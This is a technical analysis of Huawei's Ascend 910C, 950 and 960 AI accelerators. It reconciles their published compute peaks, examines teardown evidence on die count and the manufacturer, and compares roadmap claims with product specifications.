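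Neither the Tom's Hardware article nor the public part of the SemiAnalysis article, the rest of which is for subscribers, gives a core count, clock rate or counting rule for the 780 TFLOPS figure. Counting vector cores, two dies of 25 cores at 1.8 GHz would give 783 TFLOPS, and two dies of 24 cores at 1.85 GHz would give 773. But no source describes a 910C with either combination, and with so many possible inputs, some would land near 780 by chance. It is safer to treat 780 as a rounded estimate with no public derivation. The system's peak would be 289 petaFLOPS using Huawei's own figure of 752 TFLOPS per chip, and 272 petaFLOPS if only the cube cores were counted.

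Some accounts also exaggerate the system's lead over Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a 72-chip system. Tom's Hardware lists 300 petaFLOPS for Huawei and 180 for Nvidia, a ratio of 1.67. Patel and colleagues describe that as "almost double", and the text of the Tom's Hardware article calls it "166% higher", although the article's own table shows a lead of 67 percent. The article also puts Nvidia's B200 chip at 2.25 to 2.5 TFLOPS in one sentence, which is a thousand times too low, and at 2,500 TFLOPS in a table.

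TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* attributes the 300 petaFLOPS to unspecified "reports", but the same passage quotes unnamed Huawei sources on the system as a whole, so a hurried reader could mistake the figure for Huawei's. IEEE ComSoc's blog post *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System* presents the figure as a statement by Huawei, but the words it quotes refer to "early reports". Huawei is unlikely to need press reports to know the speed of its own system. Those reports most likely drew on the SemiAnalysis estimate, so the statement doesn't independently confirm 300 petaFLOPS.

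XPU.pub's *Huawei's Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China's AI Void* gives no peak for the 910C, but its author believes that the 910B is 25 percent faster than the first Ascend 910 and that the 910C has two 910B dies. Starting from the 256 TFLOPS Huawei advertised for the first 910 in 2019, that makes 640, well below the other estimates. The author probably started from 256, because according to the article the two chips' peaks are consistent with a report that the 910C is 60 percent as fast as the H100, and 640 is 65 percent of the H100's peak. Starting from the fastest first-generation version, at 320 TFLOPS, the same calculation gives 800. The low figure therefore results from comparing different bins and is no reason to doubt the higher ones.

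| Published FP16 or BF16 figure | First source and date | Basis | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 800 per package | Lennart Heim, by March 2025 | Matches two 910B1s at Huawei's listed 400 | Wccftech, TrendForce; probably EvoKernel |
| 300 petaFLOPS for 384 chips (about 780 each) | Patel and colleagues, April 2025 | None stated | Tom's Hardware; probably TechRadar and IEEE ComSoc |
| 376 per die, 752 per package | *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, June 2025 | 24 cores per die, vector cores counted | |
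| About 707 per package (implied) | Liao and colleagues, September 2025 | 24 cores per die, cube cores only | |
| 378.9 per die (758 per package) | *Ascend to Science*, July 2026 | 25 cores per die, cube cores only | |

### The documents that listed 50 cores and then 24

The two-die design also changes how to interpret the documents CSET used to conclude that Huawei had cut the fastest 910C back to the level of a 910B. The core count in those documents dropped from 50 to 24, which on CSET's reading would have lowered the peak from about 805 TFLOPS to about 376.

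If the later documents counted the cores on a single die, the earlier ones may have counted the whole package, with two dies of 25 cores each. That would still leave a drop from 25 cores per die to 24, either because Huawei lowered the specification or because the documents describe different bins. CSET believes that Huawei made the same reduction in the 910B1. If Huawei also did so in the 910C, the package went from 50 cores to 48, and its peak fell from 805 TFLOPS to 773 at an unchanged clock, or to 752 at 1.8 GHz.

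Huawei had a practical reason to count by die. In the CloudMatrix384 tests, its software treated 160 packages as 320 separate accelerators, each holding one "expert", a part of the model that handles only some of the tokens. This suits the hardware, because each die can read its own memory at up to 1,600 gigabytes per second, but the link to its neighbour in the package carries only 270 in each direction. That is not much more than the 196 each die can send to the rest of the system. A programmer therefore needs the core count for one die more than the total for the package.

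The memory is also evidence against CSET's conclusion. The package in Huawei's paper has 128 gigabytes of memory, with twice the capacity and bandwidth of the 910Bs in *Ascend to Science*. Huawei would have had little reason to put that much expensive memory on a chip with the computing power of one 910B. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, likewise describes the 910C as having two logic dies.

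Like CSET, Tom's Hardware missed the second die. It had seen a photograph of one compute die and assumed that the 910C contained only one, a mistake it acknowledged when it reported the SemiAnalysis analysis. The documents CSET quotes do not define their unit, so Huawei may also have sold a version with a single working die. But the chips in CloudMatrix384 have two, and applying CSET's reading to them would underestimate their peak by half.

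### Number formats and sparsity

According to the CloudMatrix384 paper, all the 910C's computing units support FP16, BF16 and INT8. Like the 910B, the chip has no native FP8, and Huawei presents INT8 as the substitute. The 910C's dense INT8 peak of 1,504 TOPS is 76 percent of the H100's dense FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOPS, the same ratio as in FP16.

Whether INT8 can replace FP8 depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1 uses FP8, so Huawei and SiliconFlow had to convert it to INT8 to run it on the 910C. Across 16 benchmarks, they found that the converted model's accuracy was similar to that of DeepSeek's own online service. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the converted model scored 90.8 percent and DeepSeek's service scored 91.1 percent. This is the manufacturer's own test, and it covers only inference on one model. For that use, at least, it makes sense to compare the 910C's INT8 peak with another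 chip's FP8 peak.

Beyond these three formats, *Ascend to Science* lists peaks for each die of 94.7 TFLOPS in FP32 and 189.4 in HF32, counting only the cube cores. *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* includes INT4 among the formats the 910B's cube core supports. The 910C probably supports INT4 too if it uses the same core, but none of its published peaks is for INT4.

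None of the FP16 or BF16 peaks includes a speedup from sparsity either. Huawei and SemiAnalysis both label theirs as dense. The formula indicates that the unlabeled figures are dense too, because it counts every multiplication once and reproduces them exactly or to within 1 percent. If the cube cores could double their rate on sparse matrices, as Nvidia's matrix units do, the sparse FP16 peak would be above 1,400 TFLOPS. The published figures of 1,504 and 1,600 are in that range, but both are INT8 peaks.

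It is unclear from the hardware descriptions whether the 910C has a sparse mode. Huawei may have used the word "dense" only to make clear that its figure is comparable with Nvidia's dense one. Huawei's efficiency comparison uses dense peaks for both chips. The 1,979 TFLOPS it takes for the H100 is the dense FP8 peak, although Nvidia's table also lists the same number as the sparse FP16 peak. If Huawei's programming manuals describe a sparse mode, the 910C would have an additional, higher peak, but the dense figures from 708 to 805 TFLOPS would stay the same.

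## Teardowns of the Ascend 910B and 910C

Most of the evidence for the 910B and 910C's peak specifications comes from Huawei. A teardown, in which analysts open a chip and image its parts, doesn't depend on what the maker publishes. TechInsights took apart the 910B in 2024 and the 910C in 2025, and found TSMC compute dies in both and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. Teardowns are strong evidence of who made a chip, how many dies it has and what memory it uses, but much weaker evidence of its throughput.

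### The steps of a teardown

Heise online's *Surprise* reports that TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and ground down its processor. Grinding destroys the chip, so it makes sense to X-ray the package first, which shows the number of dies and memory stacks and their approximate sizes.

Once the package is open, a microscope image of the bare die shows its layout, including repeated cores, blocks of cache and the interfaces along the edges, and analysts can measure each block. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) did this in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* for the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor of about 140 square millimetres. They could count its cores and compare their sizes with those in the previous model, but the image could not show whether Huawei had changed the internal design of the smallest cores.

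Part numbers and date codes help identify the components. In late 2023 Huawei released a laptop, the Qingyun L540, whose processor some observers attributed to SMIC. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that the processor's package was dated week 35 of 2020, a few weeks before TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. The wiring layers also matched those of an older Huawei chip, the Kirin 9000, and TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the processor.

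To identify the manufacturer from the silicon itself, analysts cut thin slices through the die, image them with an electron microscope and measure the spacing of transistors and wires. They need several measurements because two manufacturers' processes can match on one. STEEL Team and colleagues found the same 57-nanometre spacing between transistor gates in SMIC's N+3 process and TSMC's N6, but the wires in the lowest layer were 32.5 nanometres apart in the SMIC chip and about 40 in the TSMC one. The slices cover a tiny part of the die and are easy to misinterpret. One seemed to contain an unusual kind of logic from the graphics unit, but a map of its chemical elements showed that it had been cut through the adjacent memory.

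Memory is easier to identify because the stacks usually carry their maker's markings. The type of memory also sets a ceiling on bandwidth, which for the 910B casts doubt on Huawei's higher figure.

TechInsights also sells a study of the first Ascend 910's layout. TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* describes the study as covering the manufacturing process, wiring layers, memory cells and production cost, but does not mention a clock rate or peak performance.

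### TSMC or SMIC

Before the teardowns, most observers thought that SMIC made the 910B. CSET said so based on press reports. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, a Tom's Hardware article with die photographs by an enthusiast called Kurnalsalts, also named SMIC, but with an earlier version of its process than CSET did. Neither CSET nor Tom's Hardware had measured the transistors. SMIC was a reasonable guess because US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since September 2020, and TechInsights had already traced a Huawei phone processor to SMIC.

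In October 2024, Bloomberg (2024) reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made 910B in "at least one" Huawei accelerator. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with the teardown. According to the Taipei Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC about the finding before publishing it, and TSMC notified the US Department of Commerce.

heise online listed three possible explanations. Huawei could have been using chips stockpiled before the ban, TSMC could still have been making them, directly or through a third party, or SMIC could have copied TSMC's process more closely than anyone expected. Huawei and TSMC both denied having done business since 2020, and Huawei denied ever having launched the 910B.

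Huawei obtained millions of dies through a third party, Sophgo, which did not tell TSMC who the customer was. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the 910C. TSMC replied that these appeared to be the dies TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that manufacturing and shipments of that chip had since stopped. This reply is the best confirmation that TSMC made the dies, because it implies earlier production that TSMC had every reason to deny if it could.

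That reply also provides physical evidence, from outside Huawei, that the 910C uses the same compute die as the 910B. The calculations of the 910C's peak assume this.

CSET was partly right about SMIC. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC could also make the dies, but that TSMC had made the vast majority. They added that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and that all of them contained TSMC dies.

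### One compute die or two

Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* described a single main compute die in the 910C, which has two. The site had seen a photograph showing an interface that connects the compute die to another die, and it assumed that the other was a separate input-output die, as in the first Ascend 910.

A report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had correctly stated that each 910C combines two 910B dies. Because of its earlier mistake, Tom's Hardware listed this among the report's inaccuracies and insisted that the chip had "only one compute chiplet". Tom's Hardware corrected itself in April 2025, writing "We were wrong", and added that the 910C has no separate input-output die. The interface in the photograph evidently connected the die to the second compute die.

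A photograph of one die does not show how many dies the package contains, and a wrong count can halve or double an estimate of computing power. The 910C has two dies, and Huawei's peak of 752 TFLOPS for the chip works out to 376 per die. An analyst who counts finished chips but assumes one die in each will get half the correct total. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts 910C production for 2025 at 653,000 chips, which comes to 491 million TFLOPS with two dies per chip and 246 million with one.

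Combining a die count from one source with a package peak from another can produce the opposite error. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies for Huawei, enough for 1 million 910Cs at two dies each. Someone who assumed one die per chip would count 2 million chips, and multiplying that by 752 TFLOPS would give twice the true total. Multiplying by 376 would give the right total, because the chip count is doubled and the peak per chip is halved.

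A second die also does not always double a chip's computing power. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, October 2026) describes a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip with one die stacked on another. The lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuitry. An analyst has to identify what each die does before doubling any specification.

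### Estimating core counts from area

Dividing the area of a die by the area of one core can greatly overestimate the number of cores. The compute die of the first Ascend 910 measures 456 square millimetres and each core 5.7, according to CSET. Division gives 80 cores and, at 1.0 GHz, a peak of 655 TFLOPS, but the chip has 32 cores and a peak of 262 TFLOPS. Its cores cover only 182 square millimetres, or 40 percent of the die, and the rest holds cache, the network between the cores, memory interfaces and other circuits.

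The Ascend 910B's die measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or 666 square millimetres, according to the article on Kurnalsalts's photographs.

| Method | First 910 | 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole die divided by 5.7 mm² | 80 cores | 117 cores |
| 40 percent of the die divided by 5.7 mm² | 32 cores | 47 cores |
| Cores visible in the photograph | 32 cores | 25 cores |

With 47 cores at 1.85 GHz, the 910B's formula would give 757 TFLOPS, almost twice the 403 it gives for the fastest model.

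The estimate fails because Huawei also added a vector unit to each core and 160 megabytes of shared cache. STEEL Team and colleagues measured a 128-kilobyte cache block at 0.0477 square millimetres in the Kirin 9020, a phone chip that SMIC made on its N+2 process. At that density, the extra cache would take up about 61 square millimetres, or 29 percent of the 910B die's growth. Tom's Hardware thought a less dense SMIC process was the most likely reason for the larger die. That explanation is less plausible if TSMC made the die in the photograph, as it did the dies in the teardowns.

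Counting the cores in the photograph is much more reliable than dividing areas. The photograph also rules out both of CSET's explanations for the 910B's lower core count, at least for this die. The die has only 25 cores, so Huawei did not start with 32 and disable some. The die is also 46 percent larger than the first 910's, not smaller.

Even a correct count is only an upper limit on the number of active cores, because disabled cores look the same as working ones in a photograph of the whole die. Huawei's documents list 25 active cores for the original 910B1, which is every core on the die, but only 20 for the 910B4. Using 25 for a 910B4 at 1.65 GHz would give 359 TFLOPS instead of 287, an overestimate of 25 percent.

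If each die has 25 cores, a 910C cannot have more than 50, so EvoKernel's listing of 64 must be wrong. The photograph also supports Huawei's documents, which never list more than 25 cores for a 910B, and is one of the few independent checks on them.

A teardown does not reveal the clock rate, which also cannot be inferred from the manufacturing process. The first 910 ran at 1.0 GHz and the 910B1 at 1.85 GHz, although both were made on 7-nanometre-class processes. Someone who counted 25 cores on the die and assumed the first 910's clock rate would estimate the 910B1's peak at 218 TFLOPS, little more than half of Huawei's figure of 400.

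### What the samples represent

Few people can check TechInsights' work on these chips. In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its initial analyses of the 910C and released them to subscribers. The public announcement gives no die size, core count or manufacturer, so outsiders have relied mainly on journalists' summaries and TSMC's reply. Those sources are enough to establish who made the dies. The public evidence for the die's layout is mostly Kurnalsalts's photographs, and the article that presents them says only that the 910B "appears to have" 25 cores.

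The samples are also few, and chips sold under one name can differ. A forum post titled *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, which reproduces Bloomberg's full article from October 2025, reports that the Samsung and SK Hynix memory came from two different 910Cs. A teardown of only one of them would have missed a supplier. STEEL Team and colleagues similarly found that some of the 16-gigabyte Huawei phones they bought contained Samsung memory, while others contained memory from CXMT, a Chinese company.

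The mix of TSMC and SMIC compute dies has probably changed over time. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that Huawei had received 2.9 million dies from TSMC and would use them up within nine months, while SMIC's output grew. The chips that TechInsights opened in 2024 and 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to a 910C assembled in late 2026. The size of a SMIC-made 910B die is also uncertain, though 3DTested, a technology site, guesses that it is close to 700 square millimetres. If SMIC's dies have more defects than TSMC's, a larger share would fall into bins with fewer active cores, and average peak performance would drop without any change in the design.

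The firmest public identifications of SMIC's newest process, N+3, come from phone chips. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), TechInsights identified N+3 in the Kirin 9030 from its structure and dimensions, and STEEL Team and colleagues reached the same result six months later. But the Kirin 9030 has about a fifth the area of a 910B die, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights predicts that yields will be too low for N+3 to be viable for data-centre AI chips. Epoch AI nevertheless expects SMIC to use N+3 to make the compute dies of the Ascend 950, the 910C's successor. It estimates that each die is about 400 square millimetres and thinks Huawei chose the smaller size to improve yields.

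## Ascend 950: from a round number to a detailed white paper

Huawei has published enough figures to work out the peak of the Ascend 950, the 910C's successor, by subtraction, without a teardown. The first figures were round numbers. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech at Huawei's annual conference in September 2025, Xu (2025) promised 1 PFLOPS (1,000 TFLOPS) in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. He gave no core count, clock rate or FP16 peak.

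Xu announced two versions built from the same compute die. The 950PR is for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes its prompt, and the 950DT is for training and for decode, the stage in which the model generates its answer. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory than the 950DT. Xu scheduled the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the fourth.

The first product, the Atlas 350 accelerator card, came out on time in March 2026, but it was slower than the roadmap implied. TrendForce reports an FP4 peak of 1.56 PFLOPS, citing Zhang Dixuan, the head of Huawei's Ascend business. That is 22 percent below the promised 2 PFLOPS. Huawei's *昇腾 950 NPU 架构白皮书* ("Ascend 950 NPU Architecture White Paper") explains the difference. Huawei sells the chip in several bins, and the card uses the smallest.

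### The bins in the white paper

The complete chip has two compute dies with 36 AI cores in total, each with one cube core and two vector cores.

| Version | Cube cores / vector cores | Memory | FP16 (TFLOPS) | FP8 (TFLOPS) | MXFP4 (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, top bin | 36 / 72 | 144 GB at 4 TB/s | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 |
| 950PR, larger bin | 32 / 64 | 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s | 486 | 919 | 1,784 |
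| 950PR, smaller bin | 28 / 56 | 112 GB at 1.4 TB/s | 425 | 804 | 1,561 |

Huawei also lists the 950DT with 32 or 28 cube cores, and with 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144. Only the 36-core bin reaches the peaks that Xu announced.

### Separating the cube cores from the vector cores

According to the white paper, the cube cores run FP8 at twice their FP16 rate and MXFP4 at four times that rate. The listed peaks rise by less. Doubling the 32-core chip's FP16 peak of 486 gives 972, but Huawei lists 919 for FP8. The peak must therefore include something that doesn't speed up in the smaller formats, probably the vector cores.

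Huawei does not publish the two contributions separately. They can be calculated, though, if the vector cores add the same amount to every peak:

FP16 peak = cube + vector

FP8 peak = 2 × cube + vector

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the vector term. For the 32-core 950PR, 919 − 486 leaves 433 TFLOPS, the FP16 peak of the cube cores alone. If each cube core still performs 8,192 operations per cycle, as in earlier generations, the clock rate follows:

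433 trillion ÷ (32 × 8,192) = 1.65 GHz

The remaining 53 TFLOPS come from the 64 vector cores, or about 500 operations per cycle each. The nearest power of two is 512, twice the 256 of a 910B vector core. This fits Xu's statement that Huawei was "allocating more compute for vector processing".

Two inferred numbers, a clock of 1.65 GHz and 512 operations per cycle, should then reproduce every other peak in the white paper. TF32, which has the range of FP32 but only the precision of FP16, is a useful extra test. The cube cores run it at half their FP16 rate, and the vector cores presumably contribute at their FP32 rate, which is also half their FP16 rate.

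| AI cores | Format | Cube cores (TFLOPS) | Vector cores (TFLOPS) | Calculated total | White paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | MXFP4 | 1,946 | 61 | 2,007.2 | 2,007 |
| 36 | FP8 | 973 | 61 | 1,034.0 | 1,034 |
| 36 | FP16 | 487 | 61 | 547.4 | 547 |
| 32 | MXFP4 | 1,730 | 54 | 1,784.2 | 1,784 |
| 32 | FP8 | 865 | 54 | 919.1 | 919 |
| 32 | FP16 | 433 | 54 | 486.6 | 486 |
| 32 | TF32 | 216 | 27 | 243.3 | 243 |
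| 28 | MXFP4 | 1,514 | 47 | 1,561.2 | 1,561 |
| 28 | FP8 | 757 | 47 | 804.2 | 804 |
| 28 | FP16 | 378 | 47 | 425.8 | 425 |
| 28 | TF32 | 189 | 24 | 212.9 | 212 |

Every total matches if the decimals are dropped, which Huawei evidently did instead of rounding, since 425.8 became 425 and 212.9 became 212. Huawei's separate FP32 peaks for the vector cores, 27 and 23 TFLOPS, also match.

The fit is good evidence for how Huawei calculated its figures, but it determines only the product of the clock rate and the operations per cycle. A cube core twice as large, running at 0.825 GHz, would give the same peaks. That is unlikely, because the 910B's models run at 1.65 to 1.85 GHz, according to CSET's reading of Huawei's documents, and Huawei would have had to double the core's size and halve its speed. At either clock rate, the vector cores add an eighth to the cube cores' FP16 peak, up from a sixteenth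 in the 910B.

The agreement also can't show that a chip holds 1.65 GHz under load. The next section describes tests of a running 950PR, which are a separate check.

### How the chip reaches 1 PFLOPS

With all 36 cores active, the cube cores reach 973 TFLOPS in FP8. The 950DT passes the promised 1 PFLOPS only because Huawei adds 61 TFLOPS from the vector cores. It also needs the vector cores to pass its promised MXFP4 figure, since the cube cores alone reach 1,946 TFLOPS in that format. The chip would need a clock of about 1.70 GHz to reach 1 PFLOPS in FP8 without the vector cores.

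Huawei's FP8 peak of 1,034 TFLOPS adds the vector cores' FP16 rate to the cube cores' FP8 rate. If the vector cores ran twice as fast in 8-bit formats, the FP8 peak would be exactly double the FP16 peak, and it is not. For the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's arithmetic, 973 TFLOPS is the better ceiling.

The two ways of counting can also give different bins the same FP16 peak. The top bin reaches 486.6 TFLOPS with its 36 cube cores alone, and the 32-core bin reaches 486.6 with its vector cores included. An analyst with only that figure could not tell which chip it described. The FP8 peak would distinguish them, since it would be 973 TFLOPS in the first case and 919 in the second.

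None of this is visible in Xu's round numbers. Applying the subtraction to 1 and 2 PFLOPS attributes the whole peak to the cube cores and none of it to the vector cores.

### The new number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. FP8 has two common versions, one with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, the other with 5 and 2. With so few bits, large values overflow and small ones become zero, so software has to rescale the data before converting it to FP8.

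MXFP8 makes the rescaling part of the format. Each block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit power-of-two scale factor, so blocks of very small and very large values can both use the full range of the format. MXFP4 does the same with 4-bit numbers. Each number can take only eight magnitudes before scaling (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and takes up 4.25 bits, including its share of the scale factor.

HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, gives more mantissa bits to numbers near 1 and fewer to very large or very small ones. Xu said it has "a precision level close to FP16" at the speed of FP8. This could be true of a finished model's accuracy, depending on the model and training method, but it can't be true of individual numbers, because 8 bits can encode only 256 values and 16 bits can encode 65,536. Huawei lists the same peak for the chip in FP8, MXFP8 and HiF8.

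These formats raise the peak without additional cores because the hardware for one 16-bit number can handle two 8-bit ones. The same wires and storage carry twice as many numbers per cycle. Multipliers shrink even faster than the data, since their area grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length. Including the implicit leading bit, an FP16 multiplier handles 11 bits by 11, while an FP8 multiplier with a 3-bit mantissa handles only 4 by 4. Switching between formats requires some additional circuitry, but far less than a second set of cores would. The first Ascend 910 already doubled its rate in INT8 this way.

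Only programs that can use the smaller format benefit from this gain. At FP16, the Ascend 950's top bin peaks at 547 TFLOPS, 27 percent below the 752 of a 910C with 24 cores per die, counting vector cores on both. Huawei cut the cube cores from 48 to 36 and lowered the clock from about 1.8 to 1.65 GHz. Epoch AI estimates that each compute die is also about 40 percent smaller than the 910C's.

Even the promised 1 PFLOPS in FP8 was less than the 910C's INT8 peak of 1,504 TOPS. With native FP8, developers don't have to convert a model such as DeepSeek-R1 to INT8, but the new chip's 8-bit peak is about 31 percent lower. Only its MXFP4 peak exceeds the 910C's INT8 peak, by a third. Xu said Huawei would "double compute with each release", but for this release that holds only if the 910C's FP16 peak is compared with the new chip's FP4 peak.

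### Which bins Huawei sells

Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* describes a cabinet of 64 950DT chips, the building block of a system that works as one large computer. The cabinet's peaks are 114.1 PFLOPS in MXFP4, 58.8 in FP8 and 31.1 in FP16. Dividing by 64 gives about 1,783, 919 and 486 TFLOPS per chip, matching the peaks of the 32-core bin.

The smaller server in Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* has eight 950DTs and peaks of 12.48, 6.43 and 3.40 PFLOPS. These work out to 1,560, 804 and 425 TFLOPS per chip, which match the 28-core bin. So neither system has the 36-core chip that would meet the September 2025 target. Both have 96 gigabytes of memory per chip rather than the 144 Xu had announced.

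The large system has shrunk too. Xu announced up to 8,192 chips and 8 EFLOPS in FP8, where one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. The product page lists up to 1,024 chips and "up to 1 EFLOPS". 1,024 of the 32-core chips used in the cabinet would reach 0.94 EFLOPS. Huawei may still offer a larger system or a faster bin later, but a buyer who planned around the keynote would get far less compute than expected.

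Analysts still use the round numbers. Epoch AI gives the 950PR 2 PFLOPS in FP4, which is 12 percent above its larger bin and 28 percent above the one in the Atlas 350. It expects Huawei to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which would total 1,500 EFLOPS at 2 PFLOPS each but 1,171 EFLOPS if all were the 28-core version. Epoch AI also gives the 950DT 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and assumes that most of those made in 2026 will have 96 gigabytes of memory. The 96-gigabyte chips on Huawei's product pages have peaks of 919 and 804 TFLOPS, so 1 PFLOPS is 9 to 24 percent too high for them. These errors are small compared with the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power in 2026, but they matter more for an estimate of how much Huawei itself can produce.

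Unreliable databases contain far larger errors. EvoKernel's entry for the chip, *昇腾 950*, lists 2,250 TFLOPS in FP8 and 4,500 in FP4. Both figures are more than twice the peaks of Huawei's best bin, yet the entry labels them as the manufacturer's claims. It also lists 96 AI cores instead of 36. The entry is internally inconsistent too, since it puts FP8 at 1.5 times the BF16 rate but INT8 at twice the BF16 rate.

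### The revised roadmap for the Ascend 960

Huawei changed the announced figures for its next chip more than a year before the original launch date. In 2025 Xu described a single Ascend 960, due in the fourth quarter of 2027, with 2 PFLOPS in FP8, 4 PFLOPS in FP4, and twice the 950's memory capacity and bandwidth. On 17 September 2026 David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, replaced it with two chips. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives his dates as the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and the third for the 960PR. The 960DT is therefore due three quarters earlier than the original 960, and the 960PR one quarter earlier.

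The performance changed as well. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the 960PR's FP4 performance was double what Huawei had led people to expect, which would make it about 8 PFLOPS. Three days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gave a figure of 120 EFLOPS for clusters of 15,488 chips. If that is an FP4 figure, it comes to 7.7 PFLOPS per chip. Xu had planned 60 EFLOPS for a system of the same size, or 3.9 PFLOPS per chip.

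The old figure still applies to some systems, though. Wang also presented the Atlas 960E, a system of up to 4,096 Ascend 960s with 16 EFLOPS in FP4, which is again 3.9 PFLOPS per chip. Most likely one version of the 960 has kept the original peak and the other has twice as much. An analyst who doesn't specify the version could be wrong by a factor of two.

It is also unclear whether the FP8 and FP16 peaks double. They should if Huawei put twice as much silicon in the package, but they may not change at all if it redesigned the cube core to run 4-bit numbers faster. Epoch AI expects the 960's compute dies to use the same manufacturing process as the 950's, so even the doubling in Xu's plan had to come mainly from larger dies or more of them. Doubling the silicon again would be hard for a company that had just moved to smaller dies. A change to the FP4 mode therefore seems more plausible, but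 this is a guess without an FP8 figure for the 960PR.

The memory figures changed less. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), citing The Register, lists the 960DT with 288 gigabytes of memory at 9.6 terabytes per second. The capacity is what Xu had promised, and the bandwidth is 20 percent higher.

The roadmap figure was too high for most of the 950 chips Huawei sells, and it now looks too low by half for one version of the 960. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) says that some of the new numbers "still need a datasheet". An analyst can't correct these errors by marking down every announced figure by a fixed percentage. It is better to treat a roadmap figure as a target for the best bin in the smallest format, and to replace it as soon as Huawei publishes core counts.

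### Huawei's reasons to overstate or understate

Huawei tends to compare its chips with Nvidia's in whichever number format favors its own. Xu said that the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned NVL144. That ratio is based on FP8, in which Huawei claimed 8 EFLOPS and Nvidia had announced 1.2. In FP4, Huawei's 16 EFLOPS is only 4.4 times the 3.6 that Nvidia had announced.

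Huawei's comparison of the Atlas 350 with Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, is less clear. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, Huawei claims that the card's FP4 throughput is 2.87 times the H20's, which nobody can verify because the H20 has no native FP4. The ratio probably comes from FP16, because the card's 425 TFLOPS divided by the H20's commonly listed 148 is 2.87. If so, Huawei or the reporters presented a correct FP16 ratio as an FP4 ratio.

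Speakers tend to round figures up. Xu put the 384-chip system built from 910Cs at "up to 300 PFLOPS", although Huawei's own paper from three months earlier implies 289. (Since Xu used the figure, the 300 PFLOPS in circulation since April 2025 may have come from Huawei rather than outside analysts.) The effect grows with the size of the system. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* describes a planned cluster with 1 zettaFLOPS, or 1,000 EFLOPS, in FP4. Huawei planned to join 64 of the 8,192-chip systems, for a total of 524,288 chips, which would reach 935 EFLOPS with the 32-core chips now on the product page.

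Huawei also has reasons to understate its chips' performance. The US government watches Chinese chips when it decides how tightly to restrict manufacturing equipment and memory, so a very fast chip could lead to Huawei losing some of its suppliers. A cautious roadmap is also easier to beat, and the 960 announcement got good headlines for doing so. But outsiders can't distinguish a low initial target from a real improvement in the design, and the published figures for the 950 don't suggest hidden performance, since the cube and vector cores that Huawei discloses fully account for each peak.

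Figures for a product on sale deserve more trust than either kind of announcement, because a buyer can count the cores and time a matrix multiplication. Huawei's page for the Atlas 650E adds that theoretical computing power may deviate by less than 1 percent in actual tests. This probably means that the chip holds its rated clock in a test written to keep every unit busy, rather than that real programs come within 1 percent of the peak. Huawei's best published result on the 910C reached 86.8 percent of the cube cores' peak.

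## Tests on running Ascend chips: what measurement can establish

Anyone with access to a working chip can check Huawei's figures with microbenchmarks, small programs that each isolate one property of the hardware. A correct measurement proves that the chip is at least that fast, but the same chip might run faster with better software, a higher power limit or different firmware.

### Measuring each term of the formula

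To count cores, a tester launches equal blocks of work, increasing the number with each run. If each core handles one block at a time, 28 blocks on a 28-core chip take about as long as one. A 29th has to wait for a free core, so the total time roughly doubles. The number of blocks just before the jump is the number of cores the program can use.

The tester has to control how the work is divided among the chip's cores. When Zhou and colleagues used Huawei's matrix library for a job whose output was only 3 by 256 numbers, the library ran it on one of a 910B's 24 cores. The researchers' own software spread the same job over all 24, which cut its time from 882 microseconds on one core to 64.

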